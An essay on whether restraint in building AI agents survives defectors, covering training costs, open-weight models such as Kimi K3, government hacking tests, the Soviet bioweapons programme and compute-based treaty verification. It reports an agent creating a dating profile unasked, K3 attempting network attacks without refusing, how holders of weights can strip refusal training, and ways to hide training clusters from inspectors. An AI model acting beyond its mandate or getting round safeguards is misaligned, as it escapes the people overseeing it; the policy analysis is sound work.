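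Earlier projects worked hard to keep only trajectories whose code passed its tests. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, unchecked trajectories worked just as well. They suspect that even a wrong solution demonstrates useful skills, such as turning an intention into a relevant edit. If they are right, a small team can skip one of the most laborious steps. Their own team had one researcher, two engineers and two advisers, with 32 graphics processors (GPUs), and the best-known version of their agent cost about $2,000 to make.

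A model trained by imitation, though, seldom gets much better than its teacher. Shen and colleagues say that at the frontier, where no better teacher exists, reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used a version in which a model with 9 billion parameters attempted each of 16 tasks eight times per training step, for a total of 10,240 attempts over 80 steps. Attempts that scored above the average for their task became more likely, and the others less likely. *Glasseek* (2026) combined imitation and reinforcement learning to train a model of the same size to search the web.

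The table compares the costs. The dollar figures in the second and third rows are rough estimates that assume the price of about $2.08 per GPU-hour implied by the first row and ignore differences between GPUs. None of the figures includes the cost of creating the original model.

| Work | Parameters | Method | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 32 billion | Imitation | 960 | $2,000 |
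| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | 9 billion | Reinforcement learning | 168–401 per run | $350–$840 per run |
| *Glasseek* | 9 billion | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,776 | $3,700 |

A hobbyist could afford these sums, but they pay for small, specialised agents. Reinforcement learning also requires people who can run thousands of attempts safely in parallel and keep an unstable process on track. Shen and colleagues found reinforcement learning too difficult for a team of their size. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agentic version of his own system would need about as much computing power as the most advanced models, which his nonprofit couldn't afford.

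A small team can get much further by renting or downloading somebody else's model. In November 2025 Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw, a free personal agent that runs on the user's computer. It takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram, and can read email and manage calendars. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the familiar sequence of assembling the context, calling the model, running the tools and saving the result. By March 2026 GitHub users had copied the project 47,700 times. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that version 2.0, which came out at the end of August, made the program easier to install.

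Steinberger's OpenClaw, like Richards's Auto-GPT, is a scaffold around a language model. OpenClaw is useful and Auto-GPT wasn't, largely because companies had by then trained models to work inside a scaffold. The agents still do things that nobody asked for. One computer science student discovered that his had created a profile on a dating site and was screening possible matches. This is far from a catastrophe, but the agent showed more initiative than ChaosGPT did when its user asked it to destroy humanity.

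Users who rent a model also depend on the company that runs it. OpenAI could have closed the account behind ChaosGPT, and a company can refuse dangerous requests from an OpenClaw user. But nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are on the user's computer. For now, a lone defector can easily write a scaffold and can probably afford to specialise a small model, but can't produce a frontier agent without help from whoever built the frontier model.

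### The overhang objection

A ban on powerful agents would still let laboratories build highly capable predictors, so it could create an overhang, meaning capability that nobody has yet used in an agent. The first person to build one would get all of that capability at once. If predictors improved for ten years while everyone obeyed the ban, the first defector would start with ten years of improvements in forecasting and planning. Without the ban, people would have encountered a weak agent in the first year and a slightly stronger one each year after that.

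When the leading models were still mostly chatbots, one author on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, expected people to build agents whatever the rules said. The author suggested it might be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that agents would become influential before they had superb planning tools to consult. The author also thought that bringing these tools up to human level would help agents more than people, since people can already plan that well. Even safety research might backfire if it made tools more reliable for the agents that later used them.

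Whether this is a good reason to build agents early depends on how likely defection is. Suppose that building them gradually carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that a defector's sudden agent after a long ban would carry a 20% chance. The ban is then safer if the chance of defection is below 50%. In the earlier example with p at 2%, the chance of defection was about 10% for five actors and 64% for 50. The ban would therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10% to about 2% with five actors, but raise it to about 13% with 50. These numbers are invented, but they show that the author's conclusion relies on assuming that defection is close to inevitable.

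The first defector might also get less than the whole overhang. If nobody had built agents for ten years, the defector would have no strong teacher to imitate and little recent experience of training agents to draw on, so it would have to rely on reinforcement learning, which is difficult. Training might still go quickly. Shen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning stalls when a model is too weak to succeed at its tasks, but an excellent predictor would succeed more often from the start. It's hard to know which effect would be larger, and GPT-4's poor results with Auto-GPT are only weak evidence that the jump would be small.

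The case for building early also assumes that people learn the right things from weak agents. ChaosGPT was public, easy to understand and harmless, so it was about as good a warning as one could expect. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that such programs deserved "careful assessment" because they were a step towards systems that act on their own across the internet. The reporter at Vice thought the video was funny. Both reactions were reasonable, but ChaosGPT's failure was little evidence of what agents would be able to do two years later.

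In any case, companies have since built agents early without needing to be persuaded, and they now routinely turn their best models into agents. If governments agreed today on a ceiling for agents' capabilities, there would therefore be almost no overhang at first. The overhang would grow as predictors improved beyond the most capable agents the rules allowed.

Governments could prevent this by limiting predictors as well, but they would lose much of the benefit of non-agentic AI, such as its help in finding cures. They could instead let predictors improve and restrict who can use them freely. A company that kept its predictor on its own computers could look for customers who send a thousand linked questions about which action to take next, and cut them off. This wouldn't stop the company itself from defecting, or a government that seized the model. But it might cut the number of possible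 defectors from 50 to five, which is enough to make the ban worthwhile in the example above. The overhang is therefore a better argument for guarding powerful predictors than for hurrying to build agents.

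## Open-weight models: a release that cannot be recalled

A company can guard a predictor only while the weights stay on its own computers. Once it publishes them, anyone with the necessary hardware can run and modify the model, whatever the company later decides. In 2023, ChaosGPT's user ran a scaffold on a rented model that OpenAI could have switched off. Since July 2026, the same person could have used a copy of Kimi K3 instead, a model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI trained to work as an agent for long stretches.

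### What changes when the weights are public

In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). This was possible because users could access the models only through Anthropic and its partners. Moonshot launched K3 a month later and published its weights on 27 July. After that, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government could recall the copies people had downloaded.

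*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, fix a safeguard when somebody finds a hole in it, ban a user, or withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights permanently loses all of these options, because people can share copies and run them on private computers that nobody monitors.

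Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, so a release gives everyone the help that a lone defector would otherwise lack. They can specialise the finished agent for a new task or use it to train a smaller model.

One decision can therefore create thousands of possible defectors. With five laboratories, the risk of catastrophe in the earlier example was about 1%. Suppose one laboratory publishes its weights and 10,000 people or groups run them. If each has a 0.01% chance of making something dangerous, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

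The release doesn't necessarily add more risk than the laboratories do. An agent that somebody builds from a published model, with rented chips and little money, should be less likely to cause a catastrophe than a laboratory's best agent. With these invented numbers, the release adds as much risk as all five laboratories together if each dangerous agent has about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chance is 0.1%, the release adds only a tenth as much. So the number of people who have the model matters a great deal, but only once the model is good enough for one of them to do serious damage.

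### Kimi K3

K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes it as the first open model of this size, built for long programming projects, office work and reasoning. The model uses 16 of its 896 subnetworks, called experts, for each token (a word or part of a word), so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. It can take in about a million tokens at once, roughly the length of several long novels.

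Moonshot trained K3 by having it do work. Xu Youyang (许有阳, 2026) reports in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* that the company created 51,219,741 sandboxes during training and evaluation. A sandbox is an isolated temporary computer where the agent can install software, change files and run tests. That is about 5,000 times as many as the attempts in the small reinforcement-learning run described earlier, though a sandbox isn't quite the same as an attempt. A hobbyist who couldn't have paid for this training can now download the trained model.

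Moonshot also published the software that manages the sandboxes, and says in *Kimi K3开放日* that this should help others train their next models. The company withheld the training data, the models that scored K3's work and parts of the training pipeline, so outsiders can continue K3's training more easily than they can repeat it.

Running K3 takes powerful hardware, but not a data centre. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least ten chips, and in practice two servers with eight chips each. At the $2.08 per GPU-hour used earlier, 16 chips would cost about $33 an hour, and perhaps twice that at current prices. A hobbyist could afford to run K3 for a weekend, and a company, a university or a well-funded criminal gang could afford to run it all year.

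The licence does little to limit who can use K3. According to Xu, a business that sells access to K3 needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. A product built on K3 must display the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. These terms protect Moonshot's income, and someone planning a crime would ignore them.

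Moonshot concedes that K3 trails the best closed models overall, but K3 did well as an agent in the company's own tests. One test gave each model up to 24 hours to rewrite programs for graphics chips to run faster. K3 did about as well as Claude Fable 5 and much better than GPT 5.6 Sol. Late in K3's development, an early version was doing most of the team's work on speeding up such programs.

Government testers found a wider gap. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5 and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking, reached 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.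 On a test with 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never achieved full control of the target, whereas the best models did for 20 flaws on average.

The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it access to the network. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise the agent for setting off alarms, so real attacks should be harder. A success rate of one in ten might still be enough for a criminal who can try many businesses. K3 is far from being able to endanger a large part of humanity, but it is much more capable than ChaosGPT.

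### Whether the safeguards survive

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the joint assessment. The two institutes first published their findings four days before the weights came out, so they had tested the model as Moonshot offered it, before any outsider could retrain it. AISI had a similar experience with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this hardly interfered with the tests.

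Stronger safeguards might not last either. Filters and monitoring work only if the developer controls access, so anyone with the weights can run the model without them. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, stays in the weights, but AISI reports that people who have them can often reverse it easily. AISI thinks that better methods of training, auditing and controlling access could together reduce the risk. A model that never learned something dangerous might also be harder to misuse than one that learned to refuse. But a developer can't leave out skill at planning and programming, because the model would be a poor agent without it.

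This complicates the version of collective restraint that allows powerful agents once somebody has proved them safe. The proof would apply only to the weights the developer tested, and anyone with a copy could train them into something else. A developer that published a safe agent would have to prove that it stayed safe under any further training a holder could afford, which is much harder.

### How far open models lag

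The further open models lag behind the best models, the more time a careful laboratory's restraint gives the world. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. It compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the open model with the highest score so far and finds the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that open model. The lag for that day is the number of days since that date, and Epoch AI averages the daily figures.

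The estimated lag depends on the definition of "not significantly better." Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. If the open model's main score has to be strictly higher, the average lag grows to six months.

Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 shows why the choice matters. It scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. By the strict test, K2.6 still hadn't caught up on 28 May, more than six months after Gemini's release, but its range extends far enough above 153.5 that it could well be the better model.

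The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so the four-month estimate may understate how far open models lag. Epoch AI gives two more reasons to suspect a longer lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more closely to the public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

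Another analysis, *how far behind are open models*, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. To estimate the lag in hacking ability, AISI compared the release dates of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with those of similarly capable closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a figure for the newer GLM-5.3.

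| Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the strict test |
| *how far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *how far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI | Hacking, open models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI | Hacking, open models of 2026 up to June | 4–7 |
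| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 |

The methods differ too much to show a trend, but every estimate is under a year. If the leading laboratories stopped today and everyone else continued at the same pace, an open model would probably match their current best before the end of 2027.

The followers might not keep up that pace if the leaders stopped. These figures measure how quickly they repeat what someone else has already shown to be possible, sometimes by learning from the leader's model. After a halt, they would lose that help and have to make the next advance themselves. It might therefore take more than a few months for anyone to pass the leaders, even if others soon caught up with them.

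A halt would last only if everyone who publishes strong models joined it, and that group is growing. In July 2026 *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) introduced a Korean model built for long tasks. It scored 86.8 on a test of Korean office work, up from 3.4 for the previous version. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) followed in August with a 688-billion-parameter agentic model, part of a national "sovereign AI" programme. In November *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is unrelated to Moonshot's models, reported the best score among the open models it compared on one test of tool use, and a higher score than the closed GPT-5.6 Terra. Governments that fund such models to avoid depending on American or Chinese companies are unlikely to stop at those companies' request.

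### Do the lag, the chips and the defenders make this tolerable?

The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep taking on more valuable tasks. This lag gives customers a good reason to pay for a closed model, but it is less reassuring about safety, because an attacker only has to beat the victim's defences, not the best model. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, despite being six to seven months behind, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

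Trailing the best models does help if defences improve faster than people find new uses for an old model. Nobody can recall Llama 2, which Meta published in July 2023, but there is now little reason to want to, because its largest version scores 113 on Epoch AI's index and the best models of May 2026 score about 159. The danger from a release can fade even though the release is permanent. The worrying case is a model strong enough to cause a catastrophe in its first few months, before anyone has adapted.

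The need for chips offers more protection than the lag does, at least against some threats. A defector who wanted to run thousands of copies of K3 at once would need tens of thousands of chips, and the companies that own that many could notice. Retraining a model this large also takes far more hardware than running it. But smaller operations are cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with the closed models, $1.19 with the weaker V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, so $10,000 would cover more than 200 attempts with GLM-5.2.

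The hardware needed for a given level of ability also keeps shrinking. At four bits per parameter, K2-Horizon's 375 billion parameters would fit on two H200 chips, and Solar Open 2's 250 billion would just fit on one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier. Governments could limit the largest agents for a while by controlling chips, but they would have to keep lowering the threshold at which the controls apply.

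Defenders can use the same weights. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during OpenAI's breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted there, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

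Both could be right about different defenders. Hugging Face employs people who can set up a large model in an emergency, and most hospitals don't. But hospitals have other reasons to like open weights. They can keep patient records on their own computers, and no supplier or government can take the model away halfway through a project. AISI counts this dependability among the benefits of openness, along with safety research that needs access to the weights. Defectors want a model that can't be taken away for the same reason honest users do, and an open release gives it to both.

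### China's draft export controls

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the Chinese government is better placed than any other to prevent a release. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving large models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one aim is to prevent the misuse of technology such as systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson warned that such technology could endanger humanity's common security if malicious groups obtained it. This resembles Bengio's worry about who might follow the recipe.

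The draft does little about open weights, however. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so K3 stays as available as before. That exemption is hard to avoid, because an export ban can't affect copies that people abroad already have. The ministry has more choice about future releases, but it would license the open-sourcing of AI technology almost automatically, as soon as the developer reports the release.

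There are exceptions. The draft would ban exports of technology for AI-driven malware, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists the core technology of agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure and central government work. A general-purpose agent like K3 doesn't clearly fit either category, even though it can attempt cyberattacks.

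Registration may matter more than the list. MOFCOM's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final rules take effect. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open model releases, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). So registration hasn't been much of an obstacle, but through it the government learns of a release while there is still time to stop it. If officials later decided that a model was too dangerous to publish, they would only have to refuse the licence.

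Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought in August that China had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping had called both for more open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable. In the United States, The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk don't so far cover open models. If both governments reviewed models before publication, they could prevent most of the releases that matter now, but not releases from Korea or anyone else who caught up.

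### Publishing a model without goals

Moonshot trained K3 to act, so the company would clearly be a defector under a strict enough ceiling. A harder case is a laboratory that obeys the ceiling, builds only a non-agentic predictor and publishes the weights so that hospitals can use it to look for cures. Publishing the weights would also let outside researchers check whether the predictor's answers were honest.

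This laboratory has built no agent, so it isn't a defector in the sense used so far. But a scaffold and some further training can turn a predictor into an agent, and the laboratory has given everyone a predictor they couldn't have built themselves. An agreement that allowed this release would forbid only the easiest step, and would rely on 10,000 strangers not to take it.

A sensible rule would judge a model by what someone with its weights could do. Before publication, testers could spend a fixed sum, say $100,000, trying to turn the predictor into an agent. If the result exceeded the ceiling, publishing the weights would count as a breach, whatever the laboratory intended. The laboratory could still let hospitals use the predictor on its own computers and give auditors private access to the weights. A weak predictor would pass the test, and its developer could publish it.

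It is hard to decide how much testers should spend trying to convert a predictor into an agent before its release. Training gets cheaper, so a predictor that costs $1 million to convert this year might cost $100,000 in a few years. It would then fail the test, but thousands of people would already have it. The testers would therefore need to spend much more than they expect a defector to have today.

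## The Soviet biological weapons programme: a state that broke a ban in secret

When a company publishes a model's weights, everybody can find out the same day. But a government could promise not to build powerful agents and then build them in secret. The Soviet Union did something similar with biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or toxins to kill or injure. It signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then ran the world's largest biological weapons programme for about 20 years.

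### A ban without inspections

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain had already given up its own and wanted a treaty banning such weapons everywhere. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that the British draft prohibited research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention banned countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring the weapons, but included no inspections to check compliance. The two superpowers signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

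At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party had approved a massive expansion of its own programme, which dated from 1928. The programme had previously bred dangerous strains by ordinary selection, and would now use genetic engineering to make germs that resisted antibiotics or vaccines.

Much of this work went to Biopreparat, a new and supposedly civilian organisation. Biopreparat and institutes under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health together had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight reserve factories could have begun making thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order to prepare for war.

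Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, put the programme's staff at about 70,000, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. About 40,000 worked for Biopreparat, including 9,000 scientists and engineers. Another 15,000 worked at military institutes, and 10,000 worked on weapons against crops and livestock. These are one man's estimates, but even a staff half that size would be a lot of people to keep quiet.

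Most of the 70,000 people in the programme didn't officially know what they were working on. Slides published by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, describe three levels of explanation. Local people heard that an institute did civilian work, and about 15% of the work really was civilian. Many employees heard that they were developing defences against germ warfare, which the treaty allowed. Only people with a special clearance heard about the weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance. If the proportion was the same everywhere, about 500 people in the whole programme officially knew. One senior scientist thought that only an infant could have failed to work it out, so surely more knew unofficially.

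### Sverdlovsk, the defectors and the admission

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk. Maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). The Russian government's list of the dead has 68 names. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) counts 66 deaths. It leaves out three people on the list whose tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and adds one unidentified man.

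The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, its security service, confiscated the hospital records. In October a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a rumour of an accident. American analysts then went back to satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence, and as late as 1989 he told the US Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. He changed his mind after his team visited the city in 1992 and 1993. They worked out where the victims had been in the daytime, and nearly all had been in a strip about 4 km long running south from Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died along the same line up to 50 km away. Five victims lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it, starting on 2 April.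 The first illness came two days later, and in that time the wind had blown along the strip only on 2 April.

It took 15 years to publish a convincing account of an accident that killed dozens of people in a city of 1.2 million. Even then, experts disagreed about whether the accident proved that the Soviet Union had breached the treaty. Meselson's team thought that less than a gram of spores might have escaped, which was consistent with permitted defensive research. American intelligence analysts thought that pounds must have escaped.

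People inside the programme provided much better evidence. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The Federation of American Scientists says he revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Between May 1990 and July 1991, the two governments pressed the Soviet leadership as many as 15 times to end it. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he denied that it existed.

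Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and issued a decree to end it. That September, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S., UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), Russia announced that it had stopped offensive research and dismantled experimental production lines. The American and British governments believed some of the work was continuing. Russia also promised access to its military laboratories, but talks about visits broke down, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Alibek had also defected by then, so the world knew roughly what the Soviet Union had done, but not whether Russia had entirely stopped.

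### Suspicion and self-interest

Soviet weapons scientists often heard that the Americans were cheating. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that all the former scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had attended KGB briefings where officers made this claim. It was false but hard to disprove. When Soviet officials visited the former American laboratories in 1972, the health minister complained that the visit was superficial. Anyone who wanted to believe in a secret American programme could suppose it had moved to a university or a drug company.

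The United States had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the programme was secretly continuing. They ended the deception in mid-1971, some months before the Central Committee's decision.

It isn't clear how much difference this made. Leitenberg concluded, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, that the false information did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. But Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes his earlier book with Zilinskas, which suggests that the false information may have led to a massive expansion of work on anthrax. Both could be right if the Soviet Union would have cheated anyway but made more anthrax because it thought the Americans were doing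 so.

Many other motives contributed to the decision. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for molecular biology, which the Soviet state had held back for decades. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, but that everyone would support one new weapon. The generals thought they were behind the United States in other weapons and tended to copy whatever American technology they could. Zilinskas also lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret among the reasons.

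Senior intelligence officers probably knew that the United States had stopped making biological weapons. Suspicion therefore seems to have been more an argument that the programme's supporters used to persuade others than the cause of the programme. Some defence ministry officials thought biological weapons were useless, but they had no good reply to the claim that the Americans were building them. Inspections might have helped these officials answer that claim, as well as warning the Americans about the Soviet programme.

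### Why the violation was not a catastrophe

The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons on a large scale. By 1990 it had tested 13 germs or toxins and the means of delivering them, but its bombers could not have reached any part of the United States except Alaska. Its stockpiles still consisted of older, genetically unmodified strains. Other countries did not rush to follow. CBW Events (2026), which reports on meetings about the treaty, notes that the treaty still has no formal verification arrangements, but that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared.

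The Soviet programme is a counterexample to the idea that one defector makes everyone else's restraint worthless. In the terms of Bengio's argument, somebody certainly built the dangerous weapons, but the chance that they caused a catastrophe was well below 100%. Most countries' restraint still reduced the number of stockpiles, laboratories that could leak and people who knew how to make the weapons.

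A rogue AI might act without orders, though, whereas an anthrax bomb stays in its bunker until somebody orders its use, and Soviet leaders had good reasons not to give that order. The accident at Sverdlovsk is a closer comparison, because a missing filter there was enough to kill people without anyone deciding to. That outbreak ended partly because anthrax doesn't spread from person to person. An AI agent that could copy itself would be more like smallpox, which the Soviet Union had also turned into a weapon and which could have spread far beyond the city if it had leaked.

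### Would a secret AI programme be easier to find?

A factory for biological weapons can look much like a factory for vaccines, whereas training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and only about 500 data centres in the world use more than 10 megawatts. Inspectors could look for unexplained loads on the power grid. A determined state might avoid the grid by generating its own power, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

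Researchers can also count chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far to the companies that own them, and estimates that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. It is not very reassuring, because a cluster of 100,000 chips would need only a tenth of them. The paper concludes that hiding that many would be difficult but not impossible.

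*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers hiding data centres on the sea floor, although it isn't clear that anyone could build a large enough site there. It would be simpler to hide the forbidden work inside a legitimate industry, as Biopreparat did. American analysts could see Compound 19 from space and suspected that it was a weapons facility, but they couldn't see what people were doing inside. A data centre that openly serves millions of chatbot users could likewise spend part of its time training a forbidden agent. Satellites couldn't detect this, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing.

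*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore combines several methods. Inspectors would visit suspicious sites, check buildings for hidden rooms, examine the records of companies that supply data centres, and use infrared images to look for waste heat. All this becomes harder as developers get better at spreading training over many small sites.

Informants would probably matter as much as they did in the Soviet case, but an AI project might have fewer of them. Even the Soviet programme, with tens of thousands of staff, had no major defector until 17 years after the treaty was signed. A few hundred well-paid engineers might keep a secret longer, especially if AI systems did much of the research. However, engineers who train a model can test what it does, so their employer would find it harder to mislead them about its purpose.

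A large AI programme should be easier to find than Biopreparat was, but a small one might be harder. The chance of detecting a dangerous programme therefore depends heavily on how small it could be.

### A treaty that counts computation

In 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a detailed treaty design, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. The design includes on-site verification and limits on research, the two provisions that negotiators removed from the Biological Weapons Convention.

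The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

The ceiling is low enough that the treaty would have banned DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. The treaty would let people keep using existing models and would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

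To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would hardly affect ordinary users. Governments would search for existing chips using sales records, intelligence, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

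The limit of 16 makes sense for today's methods. An H100 running at half its top speed does about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would take about four years to reach the ceiling. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach it in 23 days, cost about $31 million at the same price per chip, and use only about 1.3 megawatts. Any government could afford that, and inspectors could easily miss it. But a system that breaks the ceiling isn't necessarily catastrophic. The same cluster would need more than six years to complete 10²⁶ operations, which is closer to the scale of the leading models.

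A country that refused to join would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If it began working towards superintelligence anyway, coalition members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project in other ways. Scher and colleagues do not specify these further measures, but compare them with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements, so the measures presumably include sabotage or military force.

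This would be dangerous if the evidence were poor. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of two violations, the accident at Sverdlovsk and its allies' use of toxins known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. The first accusation was right, but investigators eventually found the second unsubstantiated. A coalition that relied on similar intelligence might bomb a country's data centre over a false accusation, or wait 15 years for proof while the country finished its agent.

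The treaty also does little about agents that people can make from existing models. Shen and colleagues' coding agent took 960 GPU-hours of training, which a group with 16 chips could complete in two and a half days. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model were already dangerous to run, governments would need more intrusive controls on its use. They consider this a reason to stop before anyone trains such a model.

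### When training gets cheaper

A fixed limit on training computation restricts ability less over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ after about 2.6 years at the sixfold rate, or about 4.2 years at the threefold rate. Either way, developers could soon match the ability of a model forbidden today without exceeding the limit.

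The hidden cluster could also be smaller. The table shows how many H100s are needed to train such a model in 90 days, again assuming they run at half speed.

| Years from now | Chips needed if the cost falls threefold a year | Chips needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| 1 | 8,600 | 4,300 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 710 |
| 3 | 950 | 120 |
| 4 | 320 | 20 |
| 5 | 110 | 3 |

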